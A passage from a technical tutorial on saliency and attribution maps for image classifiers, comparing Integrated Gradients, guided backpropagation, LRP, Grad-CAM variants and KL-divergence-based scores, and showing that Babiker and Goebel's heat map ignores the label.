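The method's known fault is that its result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 2 in the same example, the result is 0, because the score is the same at 2 and at 3. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) also gives a value of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline. With an all-black baseline, a pure black racket grip always gets zero, however much the network relies on it. Using a blurred copy of the photo or an average of many training photos as the baseline avoids this problem, but each gives a different map because it compares the photo with something else.

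### Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass crosses a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets a slope through if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The older deconvolutional network (deconvnet) method lets it through if the slope itself is positive. Guided backpropagation lets it through only if both conditions hold, as the table shows for three units.

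| Value entering the ReLU | Slope arriving from the layer above | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

People choose it because a single backward pass gives a clean picture, often close to a line drawing of the object. But it discards negative slopes, so the map can't show evidence against the class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call this a clear drawback. The maps also stay much the same when random weights replace the trained ones, so a sharp outline is poor evidence of what the network learned.

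Guided Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. Guided backpropagation gives similar pictures for "cat" and "dog" on a photo with both animals. The multiplication removes the lines outside the chosen class's region, so the resulting map is both detailed and specific to that class. However, the detail still comes from guided backpropagation, so crisp whiskers inside the bright region don't show that the network used the whiskers. The region can also be misplaced in all the ways that a Grad-CAM map can.

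### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target class's score at the output and shares it out among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. The share that a unit receives is called its relevance. If input i has the value aᵢ and the weight wᵢⱼ connects it to unit j, its contribution to that unit is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ. The ε rule divides the unit's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these contributions:

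Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε).

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and its inputs contributed 4, 3 and −1. With ε = 0, the inputs receive relevances of 4, 3 and −1. If two inputs had contributed 5 and −4.9 instead, they would receive 300 and −294, because the divisor, the sum of the contributions, would be only 0.1. Adding ε, a small constant with the same sign as the sum, makes the divisor larger, so with ε = 0.5 the two inputs would receive 50 and −49. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for what ε and the bias terms absorb.

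LRP needs only one backward pass and does well in recent comparisons, but the user has to choose among rules, and the choice changes the map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares 30 settings of the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, on VGG-16. The setting that best matched the objects' outlines differed from the one that did best in a pixel-erasing test. Sarpong and Commey note that on a ReLU network without bias terms, the ε rule reduces to each input's value times its gradient.

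### Why two maps of one photo disagree

Correct implementations of Integrated Gradients can produce different maps for the same network and photo if they use different baselines. Sarpong and Commey give an example with two features and the score x₁ · x₂, at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, because only the second feature changes along the path. Both maps sum to 1, the difference in score between the input and the baseline.

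Maps can also differ because they explain different scores, such as a logit and a probability, or because they score features of different sizes. A map that ranks patches well may rank individual pixels poorly. *Playing the Network Backward* compared maps by erasing the parts of a photo that each ranked highest and recording the average logit, which should fall quickly if the map is good. On ResNet-50, erasing individual pixels, up to 20% of the photo, gave a lower average logit for input gradients than for Grad-CAM (5.91 against 6.15). Erasing patches of 39×39 pixels gave a lower average for Grad-CAM than for input gradients (4.34 against 5.03).

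Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use such maps, built around five choices that the authors of a study should state:

| Choice | Question it answers | Example of a method it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to combinations of the others |
| Reference | What is the photo compared with? | Integrated Gradients |
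| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the photo? | Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered photos count as nearby? | Covering patches of the photo |
| Conservation rule | What quantity do the layers pass back? | LRP |

They also argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share these choices. Someone comparing an Integrated Gradients map with a Grad-CAM map of "racket" should at least use the same logit for both and sum the pixel scores over 16×16 squares. Grad-CAM has no baseline, so some difference unrelated to the network will remain.

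### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a person can tell from a map how the network's score would change if one feature changed. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores it gives the features add up to the network's score on the photo minus the network's average score over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the network's score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole network. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

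Suppose a person sees the map for a photo and has to decide between two ways the network's score might behave as one pixel's value varies within a small range around its current value, such as rising or falling as the pixel gets brighter. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct decision over all networks whose score rises, and q the lowest over all networks whose score falls. By the theorem, p + q can't exceed 1, whatever rule the person uses, and tossing a coin already gives p + q = 1.

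The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the small range, as an all-black image does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. It also assumes that the set of possible networks includes functions that have the chosen behaviour inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The one-variable example shows why the theorem holds. With an input of 3 and a baseline of 0, completeness alone forces the attribution to be s(3) − s(0). This equals 1 for the score min(x, 1), which is flat at x = 3, and for x/3, which is rising there. It also equals 1 for a score that climbs from 0 to 2 at x = 2 and then falls to 1 at x = 3. The attribution therefore can't be used to infer how the score behaves near 3. Linearity makes the same argument work for a pixel in a photo, and Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem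 to groups of features, so adding up attributions over a region doesn't avoid the problem.

The theorem shows that the map alone can't guarantee a correct inference about the network's behaviour near the photo. It doesn't show that the map of a particular VGG-16 is wrong, and knowing more about the network can make the inference valid. If the network is linear, for example, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, because Integrated Gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements.

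Input gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM fall outside the theorem because they aren't complete in this sense. LRP also falls outside it, because its total is the whole score with no baseline subtracted. Methods outside the theorem can still fail. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether maps could predict which direction of change raised the output and which pixels mattered most. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered images, all did about as well as guessing. This is strong evidence against interpreting single pixels, but the experiment didn't test region maps.

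For a specific question, such as whether a network is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, they recommend running the network many times instead. If the network's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an output change of more than 1% with over 90% probability and no false alarms.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility result, for simple functions with one group of correlated features. Even for these functions, scores for single features fail, but scores for groups can work. This is a reason to score regions even when a finer map is available.

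### How the methods rank in 2026

The comparison in *Playing the Network Backward* used 565 test photos from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes a photo as a sequence of patches. The table gives the share of each map's total score that falls inside the outline (higher is better) and the average logit while the researchers erased up to 20% of the pixels (lower is better).

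| Method | ResNet-50, inside outline | ResNet-50, logit | ViT-B/16, inside outline | ViT-B/16, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 48.1% | 5.91 | 41.1% | 8.08 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 51.0% | 5.83 | 45.8% | 7.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 54.9% | 5.17 | 51.7% | 7.02 |
| LRP, ε rule | 60.3% | 5.14 | 59.2% | 6.88 |
| LRP, γ rule | 71.1% | 4.53 | 64.4% | 6.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.4% | 6.15 | not tested | not tested |

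LRP with the γ rule came first on both measures for both networks, as did the ε rule on VGG-16. The researchers' own method, an adaptation of LRP, put slightly more of its score inside the outlines than the γ rule did on ResNet-50 (71.9%), but it did worse than the γ rule when they erased pixels. Grad-CAM was by far the steadiest method in the table. Under random noise, its map on ResNet-50 changed by at most 29% of its size on average, compared with 145% for input gradients. The comparison left out guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

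These rankings may not carry over to other tasks. Katakam also trained very small networks on XAI-TRIS, a set of 8×8 images in which a four-pixel shape determines the label, so the correct pixels are known. When the shape moved and rotated from image to image, Integrated Gradients had an average overlap of 0.540 with the correct pixels, against 0.242 for SmoothGrad and 0.225 for input gradients. When the shape stayed in place but multiplied the brightness of a random background, Integrated Gradients scored 0.048, below the 0.060 of a random map, and SmoothGrad scored 0.165.

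## Choosing the score to explain: logit, probability or KL divergence

Grad-CAM, input gradients and LRP all start at the network's output with one number per class. An ordinary Grad-CAM map explains a logit, so it starts with 1 for the target class and 0 for the rest. Explaining the probability of "racket" or a KL divergence instead takes the same backward pass with different starting numbers, but the map then shows which parts of the photo affect that score rather than the logit.

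### The gradient of the divergence

To explain a KL divergence, the user picks a target distribution y and compares the network's probabilities p with y. The simplest target is one-hot, with 1 for the target class and 0 for every other class. The direction has to be KL(y‖p), because KL(p‖y) is infinite for a one-hot target.

By the softmax formula, ln p(i) equals s(i) − ln Σ exp(s(j)). Putting this into the divergence gives

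KL(y‖p) = Σ y(i) · ln y(i) − Σ y(i) · s(i) + ln Σ exp(s(j)).

The last term has no y in it because the target probabilities add up to 1. If logit s(k) rises slightly, the first term stays the same, the second changes at the rate −y(k), and the third changes at the rate exp(s(k)) / Σ exp(s(j)), which is p(k). The gradient is therefore

∂KL(y‖p)/∂s(k) = p(k) − y(k).

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same gradient for cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which differs from the divergence only by the first term. It holds for any target that adds up to 1. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, for example, use it with a target spread over a whole vocabulary, to train a small language model to copy a larger one. With a one-hot target, the divergence is simply −ln p for the target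 class. (Babiker and Goebel's 2017 heat map also involves a KL divergence, but puts it to a different use.)

Suppose a network with three classes gives logits of 4 for "racket", 3 for "ballplayer" and 0 for "warplane". Softmax turns them into p = (0.721, 0.265, 0.013). With "racket" as the one-hot target, the KL divergence is 0.327 nats and its gradient with respect to the logits is (−0.279, 0.265, 0.013). The divergence falls as the evidence for "racket" grows, so a map of that evidence uses the negative gradient, (0.279, −0.265, −0.013).

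In the photo, the racket's strings raise only the "racket" logit, while the player's arm raises the "racket" and "ballplayer" logits equally. The "racket" logit gives both features a weight of 1. The divergence gives the strings a weight of 0.279 and the arm only 0.013, because the effects of the arm's two logit increases on the divergence nearly cancel.

Removing one unit of the strings changes the logits to (3, 3, 0), and the probability of "racket" falls from 0.721 to 0.488. Removing one unit of the arm changes them to (3, 2, 0), and the probability falls only to 0.705. The logit map shows all the evidence for "racket", while the divergence map shows the evidence that distinguishes it from the other classes.

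In many methods, the probability gives the same map as the divergence. The slope of a probability is the slope of its logarithm times the probability, so here the starting numbers, (0.201, −0.191, −0.010), are 0.721 times those of the divergence. Scaling each map from 0 to 1 removes that factor, so the two Grad-CAM maps are identical. Maps of the two scores can differ if a method averages over several images, because the factor changes from image to image. In a test on VGG-19, Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between Grad-CAM maps of the probability and of its logarithm, but they did see one with RSI Grad-CAM, which follows a path from a baseline to the photo.

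### Evidence that a logit map cannot separate

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves how the maps are related. Let M(k) be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class k, before the final ReLU, and t the target class. The map for the probability of t is then

p(t) · Σ p(k) · (M(t) − M(k)),

where the sum runs over the other classes. Each rival's map is subtracted in proportion to its probability. In one example with a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, a boxer, and the probability map does not. Selvaraju and colleagues got logit maps that separated a cat from a dog, so the overlap depends on the network and the photo.

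A single logit is also partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number varies from photo to photo. Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks could therefore give the same probabilities but very different logit maps.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) proves that a logit map can mark a place that has no effect on any probability. The paper alters a network by adding the same amount to every logit, and this amount depends strongly on the top left cell of the last pooling layer. The probabilities and the probability maps stay the same, but the logit maps become strongly distorted. Because the alteration was deliberate, it gives little indication of how often ordinary training causes this problem.

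### When the network is nearly certain

The divergence also has a weakness, because its gradient nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain. If the "racket" logit in the example rises from 4 to 14, the probability of "racket" rises to 0.99998 and the gradient shrinks to about (−1.8, 1.7, 0.1) × 10⁻⁵, roughly 16,000 times smaller than before. This is saturation again, now caused by softmax. The probability can't rise above 1, so small changes to the photo hardly affect it.

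Rescaling the map restores its pattern but not the size of its values. Dividing the starting numbers by the first one gives (1, −0.953, −0.047) for both the confident and the unsure network, so the rescaled map can't show which network was more certain. When maps are compared or averaged across photos without rescaling, the photos with confident predictions contribute almost nothing.

Rounding can make the target's starting number exactly zero, and no rescaling can then recover it. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* describes a photo of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that ResNet-18 classifies with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Computers often store such values as 32-bit numbers, which can't distinguish 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ from 1. The logit map marked the animal correctly, but the probability map did not.

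A common choice is to explain the logit, because backpropagation from it always starts with a gradient of 1. *GAUGE* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the predicted class's logit for this reason when scoring parts of an input, such as image patches. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, but accept that Grad-CAM may do better with logits. They recommend probabilities for methods that average along a path, such as Integrated Gradients.

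*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse. CAM methods did better with probabilities, path methods did better with logits, and the results for plain gradients fluctuated. Because the findings conflict, the type of method is a poor basis for choosing the score.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log probability. In the example, this gives starting numbers of (1.279, −0.265, −0.013), and the map marks the axolotl correctly. But with logits of (14, 3, 0), the starting numbers become almost exactly (1, 0, 0), which gives the plain logit map. The rival classes have almost no effect when the network is certain, so one map can show what distinguishes the class from its rivals while another made the same way shows only what supports the class.

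Another solution is the weighted contrast (Wang and Wang, 2022), which computes the rescaled pattern directly. It subtracts the rivals' maps from the target's map, weighting each rival by a softmax over the rivals alone. In the example, the weights are exp(3)/(exp(3) + exp(0)) = 0.953 for "ballplayer" and 0.047 for "warplane", the same as above. The weights don't depend on the target's logit, so they don't shrink when the network is confident.

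Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. For nine networks, they first changed the pixels of ImageNet photos very slightly in the direction each map indicated. Changes along the logit's gradient raised the logit, and changes along the weighted contrast raised the probability and accuracy.

They then fine-tuned a version of VGG-16 on CUB-200, a set of bird photos, and selected photos where the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1. For each of the top two species, they kept the regions that its Grad-CAM map marked as positive and blurred the rest. They changed the same number of pixels for both kinds of map. The table gives that species' average share of the pair's combined probability.

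| Species explained | Full photo | Regions from logit map | Regions from weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most probable | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

The contrast was much better at finding what favours one species over the other, and replacing the removed pixels with zeros or average colours gave similar results. This test suits the contrast because it measures only the balance between two close rivals, so it doesn't show that the contrast is better at finding all the evidence for a species.

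### Softmax-Gradient LRP

The same choice arises in LRP, which normally starts with the target's logit. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) starts with the gradient of the target's probability instead. The starting relevance is p(t) · (1 − p(t)) for the target class and −p(t) · p(k) for every other class k. This equals the KL gradient multiplied by −p(t).

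For the logits (4, 3, 0), ordinary LRP starts with (4, 0, 0) and Softmax-Gradient LRP with (0.201, −0.191, −0.010). An earlier method, Contrastive LRP, starts with (4, −2, −2), which penalises the other classes equally. On ImageNet, that spreads the penalty over 999 classes, most of which have nothing to do with the photo. Softmax-Gradient LRP puts most of the penalty on the other classes with high probabilities. For example, its map for a photo labelled "spider web" leaves out almost all of the spider.

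Iwana and colleagues tested Softmax-Gradient LRP on VGG-16 with 50,000 ImageNet photos. They covered a small patch, from 1×1 to 9×9 pixels, around the highest point of each map and measured how the target's probability changed. When the target was the true class, patches placed using Softmax-Gradient LRP lowered the probability more than those placed using the two other LRP methods at every patch size. Patches placed using Guided Grad-CAM lowered it slightly more than Softmax-Gradient LRP did at 5×5 pixels and larger.

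The differences were clearer when the target was the second most probable class. Softmax-Gradient LRP did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than Contrastive LRP. Covering the highest point of the ordinary LRP map raised the second class's probability, which suggests that the point lay on the top class's object.

The method does poorly when the target object fills the whole photo or is a minor part of it, which Iwana and colleagues attribute to the subtracted classes overwhelming the target. Softmax saturation also affects the method, since all its starting values shrink towards zero as p(t) approaches 1.

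### Other targets and particular rivals

The target y can be a class other than the predicted one. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues ask "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the prediction and Q is a class the user picks. They set the one-hot target to Q, backpropagate the gradient of the loss to the last convolutional layer and weight the feature maps as in Grad-CAM. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the method Contrast-CAM.

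If Q is "ballplayer" in the example, p − y is (0.721, −0.735, 0.013). The signs stay as they are because the map should show what pushes the network away from Q. The map is roughly the "racket" map minus the "ballplayer" map. It doesn't saturate when the network is confident in P. For example, with logits of (14, 3, 0), the starting numbers are almost exactly (1, −1, 0).

For a photo of a spoonbill, the ordinary Grad-CAM map highlights the body, and the map for "rather than flamingo" highlights the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos. On VGG-16, the map for "bull mastiff rather than boxer" highlights the dog's snout. Most of the 999 possible comparisons for an ImageNet photo are uninteresting, however. The maps for "rather than golf ball" and "rather than minibus" both highlight the dog's face. Prabhushankar and colleagues give examples but no measurements, so their work doesn't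 establish how reliable the maps are. *Finer-CAM* (2025) applies a similar idea to classes that look alike, such as bird species or car models, where only a few of the cues for a class also distinguish it from its lookalikes.

If Q is the same class as P, the method starts from the plain KL gradient, (−0.279, 0.265, 0.013), so the map marks the evidence for rival classes that keeps the network from being certain. In the bull mastiff photo, it highlights a cat.

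Selvaraju and colleagues' counterfactual maps have a similar purpose but can miss such evidence because they flip the sign of the logit's slopes. Suppose a ball in the photo raises the "ballplayer" logit but doesn't change the "racket" logit. The slope of the "racket" logit is then zero for the ball, so the ball appears in neither the ordinary map nor the flipped one, even though it lowers the probability of "racket". The KL gradient gives the ball a weight of 0.265.

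A uniform target, which gives every class the same probability, requires no choice of class. The divergence from it grows as the network's prediction moves away from uniform, so the signs again stay as they are. With three classes, the starting numbers are (0.388, −0.068, −0.320), and the map shows evidence for whichever classes have above-average probability. When the network is certain, the numbers remain nonzero, but they amount to subtracting the plain average of the other classes' maps from the predicted class's map. With many classes, this changes the map little. Eriksson and colleagues found that on the bird photos, maps with the average subtracted looked extremely similar to logit maps.

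The table lists the starting numbers for the three classes of the example, with signs chosen so that positive numbers mark evidence for "racket".

| Score | Logits (4, 3, 0) | Logits (14, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| "Racket" logit | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "Racket" probability | 0.201, −0.191, −0.010 | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| KL from one-hot "racket" | 0.279, −0.265, −0.013 | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Weighted contrast | 1, −0.953, −0.047 | 1, −0.953, −0.047 |
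| KL from one-hot "ballplayer" | 0.721, −0.735, 0.013 | 1.000, −1.000, 0.000 |
| KL from uniform | 0.388, −0.068, −0.320 | 0.667, −0.333, −0.333 |
| "Racket" logit minus "ballplayer" logit | 1, −1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change a score whose starting numbers add up to zero. They add up to zero in every row except the first. The second and third rows are the only ones that saturate.

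### Scaled directed divergence for faces

A face recognition network has to distinguish hundreds of people whose faces share the same layout, so the maps for different people overlap heavily. Shadman, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization*, address this with scaled directed divergence, a technique that Verenich, Murshed and colleagues introduced in 2021 for images of COVID-19 and pneumonia. Despite its name, it isn't a KL divergence and uses no probabilities in its formula. It subtracts class activation maps from each other:

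SDD(i,j) = exp(α · (F · M(t,i,j) − Σ M(k,i,j))).

M(t,i,j) is the CAM value of the target person t at row i, column j, and the sum runs over the rivals k. Shadman and colleagues use the five most probable people, so there are four rivals. The factor F compensates for differences in strength between the maps. It is the number of maps times the rivals' average strength, divided by the target's strength, and is kept between the number of maps and 50. The parameter α lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and controls how strongly the exponential exaggerates the differences. The printed formula for α is circular, because it uses the standard deviation of the finished map, which depends on α.

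If all five maps are equally strong, F is 5. The inner brackets then contain M(t) plus the four differences M(t) − M(k), so one full copy of the target's map remains after the subtraction. Each rival counts equally, whatever its probability. In one test photo, the network gave the correct person a probability of 99.025% and each of the four rivals between 0.087% and 0.118%. The KL gradient would be tiny here, but the subtraction works as usual.

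Shadman and colleagues fine-tuned AdaFace, a 100-layer ResNet, on FaceScrub, which has 43,148 photos of 530 people. The network identified 96.33% of the test photos correctly. They then removed the 20% of each photo that the map scored highest, or kept only that 20%, and compared the effect with doing the same to random regions of equal size. The table gives averages over 4,494 test photos.

| Test | Measure | Scaled directed divergence | Random regions |
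|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% removed | Drop in confidence | 62.33% | 42.50% |
| Top 20% removed | Prediction changed | 51.36% | 29.73% |
| Only top 20% kept | Drop in confidence | 69.43% | 82.21% |
| Only top 20% kept | Prediction changed | 57.68% | 79.93% |

The regions the maps highlight clearly matter more than random ones. But the comparison doesn't include the ordinary CAM of the same person, so it can't show that subtracting the rivals helped. The exponential can't have contributed to these results, because it preserves the order of the scores and so leaves the top 20% unchanged. It does make the highlighted area look narrower, which Shadman and colleagues claim as an advantage of the method.

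### A rule for choosing

The score to explain should depend on what the map is meant to show. The logit of a class is a good choice for finding everything in a photo that supports that class, though the map may include evidence shared with other classes. The logit is also a good choice for a class with a predicted probability near zero, because the slope of the probability is near zero there too.

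The weighted contrast, which is the KL gradient without the saturation, helps explain why the network preferred its answer to all the alternatives. Printing the probability next to the map is useful because the rescaling hides how certain the network was. The difference between the two logits is the better score to explain when the question is about one particular rival.

For a wrong prediction, it helps to map the predicted class first, because a map of the true class shows only the evidence for the right answer. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* describes a tiger shark that ResNet-18 labelled "hammerhead". The map for "hammerhead" highlighted the shark's tail, which suggests that the network confused the tails of the two species. Selvaraju and colleagues mapped both the predicted and the true class for VGG-16's mistakes, and found that some of the mistakes came from ambiguous ImageNet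 labels.

A heat map that explains a misclassification should compare the predicted class with the true one. The KL divergence from the true label does this if the signs of p − y are kept, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is the one-hot label. If VGG-16 labels a photo of a ballplayer "racket", the positive regions are those that pushed it towards "racket" and away from "ballplayer". Saturation at the softmax isn't a concern, because the true class of a misclassified photo has a probability of at most one half, so the value of p − y backpropagated from that class is at least 0.5 in size.

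## The KL-divergence heat map of Babiker and Goebel, step by step

Measuring the KL divergence between a label and the network's softmax probabilities gives the gradient p − y. Babiker and Goebel's 2017 heat map also uses a KL divergence between the network's output and the true label, but without softmax. They convert the 1,000 raw class scores into similarities between pairs of classes, do the same with the label, and take the gradient of the divergence between the two sets of similarities. The formulas come from t-SNE, a method for drawing scatterplots.

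Babiker and Goebel presented the method in a short paper for a symposium on interpretable machine learning at the 2017 NIPS conference. They wanted to make up for the loss of position information in the fully connected layers by weighting the feature maps with evidence from the output. In the equations as printed, however, the label, the class and the divergence all cancel, so the heat map is the unweighted sum of the feature maps.

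### What t-SNE computes

*Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) presents t-SNE, a method for showing data with many dimensions on a flat page. A handwritten digit of 28×28 pixels, for example, is a point with 784 coordinates. t-SNE places each digit on the page so that similar digits are near each other.

It first measures how similar the points are in the original data. The similarity of point j to point i is the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour, if it picked according to a Gaussian centred on itself:

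P(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²).

Here d is the distance between two points, and the sum runs over all points k other than i. The user sets the width σᵢ by choosing a perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the program searches for the σᵢ that gives that value. The perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of i's probabilities in bits, and it works as a smooth count of i's neighbours. If i's probabilities are spread equally over 30 points, the perplexity is 30. The program then averages P(j|i) and P(i|j) and divides by the number of points n, so that P(i,j) = (P(j|i) + P(i|j)) / 2n.

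On the page, t-SNE uses a Student-t distribution instead of a Gaussian:

Q(i,j) = (1 + d(i,j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + d(u,v)²)⁻¹,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points. This similarity falls off slowly. At a distance of 4, the top of the fraction is 1/17, whereas exp(−4²) is about one ten-millionth. The slow fall lets t-SNE place moderately different points far apart on the page, where they would otherwise crowd together.

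t-SNE then moves the points to reduce KL(P‖Q), following the gradient

∂KL/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (P(i,j) − Q(i,j)) · (yᵢ − yⱼ) · (1 + d(i,j)²)⁻¹,

where yᵢ is the position of point i on the page. Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the terms to springs. A pair that is too far apart for its similarity pulls together, and a pair that is too close pushes apart. The gradient has one entry per point, which gives the direction in which that point should move. In their experiments, the points took 1,000 such steps.

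### From class scores to a heat map

In Babiker and Goebel's version, each point is a class, and its only coordinate is the class's raw score. VGG-16 therefore gives 1,000 points on a line, which form 499,500 pairs. The points don't move, because the method computes the gradient once and uses it as weights.

1. Run the photo through the network, and keep the raw class scores and the feature maps xᵢ of one convolutional layer. The paper doesn't specify the layer.
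2. Turn the scores into similarities with the Student-t formula above.
3. Turn the true label into similarities too. For this step the paper says only that it estimates them "with perplexity", which points to the Gaussian formula.
4. Compute the gradient z of the KL divergence between the two sets of similarities.
5. Standardise the gradient: α = (z − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean of the entries of z and σ their standard deviation.
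6. Multiply the feature maps by the absolute values of α and add up the products: E = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · |αⱼ|. The index i runs over feature maps and j over the entries of α.
7. Normalise E for display.

The gradient in step 4 is most naturally read as the t-SNE gradient with the scores as positions, since Babiker and Goebel refer to the t-SNE paper for the derivation. The paper writes it as δy′/δy, where y′ stands for the scores and y for the label. Taken literally, that is the rate at which the scores change with the label, which has no clear meaning when the label is fixed. The t-SNE gradient always has a mean of zero, because each pair of scores contributes two terms of equal size and opposite sign. Step 5 therefore only divides by the standard deviation.

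Similarities built from distances don't depend on which of two scores is higher. If every other class has a score of 0, the similarities and their divergence from the label are the same whether "racket" has a score of 4 or −4. Yet the first network strongly favors the right answer and the second ranks it last. The gradient changes sign between the two cases, but step 6 removes that difference by taking absolute values. The softmax–KL gradient, p − y, doesn't have this problem.

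### A label with no near neighbours

Step 3 works poorly with an ordinary one-hot label. With 1,000 classes, the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the other 999. Those 999 are all equally far from the true class, so the Gaussian gives each of them a probability of 1/999 whatever its width, and the perplexity is 999.

Any other class has 998 classes at distance 0 and the true class at distance 1. A very narrow Gaussian gives the true class almost no weight, so the perplexity is about 998. A very wide one weights all 999 classes almost equally, so the perplexity approaches 999. No width can bring the perplexity below 998, so the usual settings of 5 to 50 are impossible. A program searching for one would keep narrowing the Gaussian until it reached its step limit or a rounding error. Babiker and Goebel don't report the perplexity they used.

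The resulting similarities depend very little on the label. With the narrowest Gaussian, a pair that includes the true class has a similarity of about 0.0000005, and every other pair has about 0.000001. With the widest, all pairs have the same similarity, whatever the label. Even with the narrowest, the similarities for the label "racket" and those for the label "ballplayer" are only about 0.0007 nats apart.

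### Why the label cancels

The formula in step 6 has a simple flaw. The gradient has one entry per class, so α has 1,000 entries, while the feature maps xᵢ number 512 at conv5_3. Nothing in the formula links a particular entry of α to a particular feature map. Every feature map gets multiplied by every entry, and the double sum splits into two factors:

Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · |αⱼ| = (Σⱼ |αⱼ|) · (Σᵢ xᵢ).

The first factor is the same number for every cell of the grid. For 1,000 standardised values, it always lies between about 45 and 1,000. The second factor is the sum of all the feature maps. Normalising the map in step 7, for example by dividing by its largest value, removes the first factor, so the finished heat map depends on the photo, the network and the layer, but not on the label, the target class or the KL divergence.

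This result comes from analysing the printed equations, not from running Babiker and Goebel's program, which may do something different. But the equation is unlikely to be a simple misprint, because the paper's pseudocode has the same structure, with a loop over all the entries of α inside a loop over the feature maps. On VGG-16, this procedure multiplies a feature map by a number 512,000 times, while adding the feature maps together would give the same picture with 511 additions.

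A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a network has three classes, with scores of 4 for "racket", 3 for "ballplayer" and 0 for "warplane", and two feature maps, [[4,0],[0,0]] and [[0,0],[0,4]]. The first responds only in the top left corner and the second only in the bottom right. The table shows the steps for each possible true label, using a very narrow Gaussian for the label's similarities.

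| True label | Gradient z | Sum of the absolute values of α | Both corners before normalising | Both corners after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racket | −0.556, 0.901, −0.345 | 2.80 | 11.2 | 1 |
| Ballplayer | −0.321, 0.601, −0.281 | 2.83 | 11.3 | 1 |
| Warplane | −0.056, 0.101, −0.045 | 2.82 | 11.3 | 1 |

The gradient for "racket" is about ten times as large as the one for "warplane", but standardising removes most of that difference and normalising removes the rest. Any other α, even one made of random numbers, would also highlight both corners equally. If the network recognised rackets only by the top left corner, the map would be wrong to highlight the other corner.

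Grad-CAM avoids the problem because it gives each feature map its own weight. In the example, a weight of 2 for the first feature map and 0 for the second would highlight only the top left corner.

The sum of the feature maps can still look like a good explanation because it tends to be bright on whatever objects the photo contains. In a photo with one main object, a map that ignores the class will often highlight the same place as a map that uses it. The plain sum should also highlight part of the blind zone of the masked VGG-16, as Eigen-CAM did, because neither method uses anything from the layers after the feature maps.

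### What would make the map depend on the label

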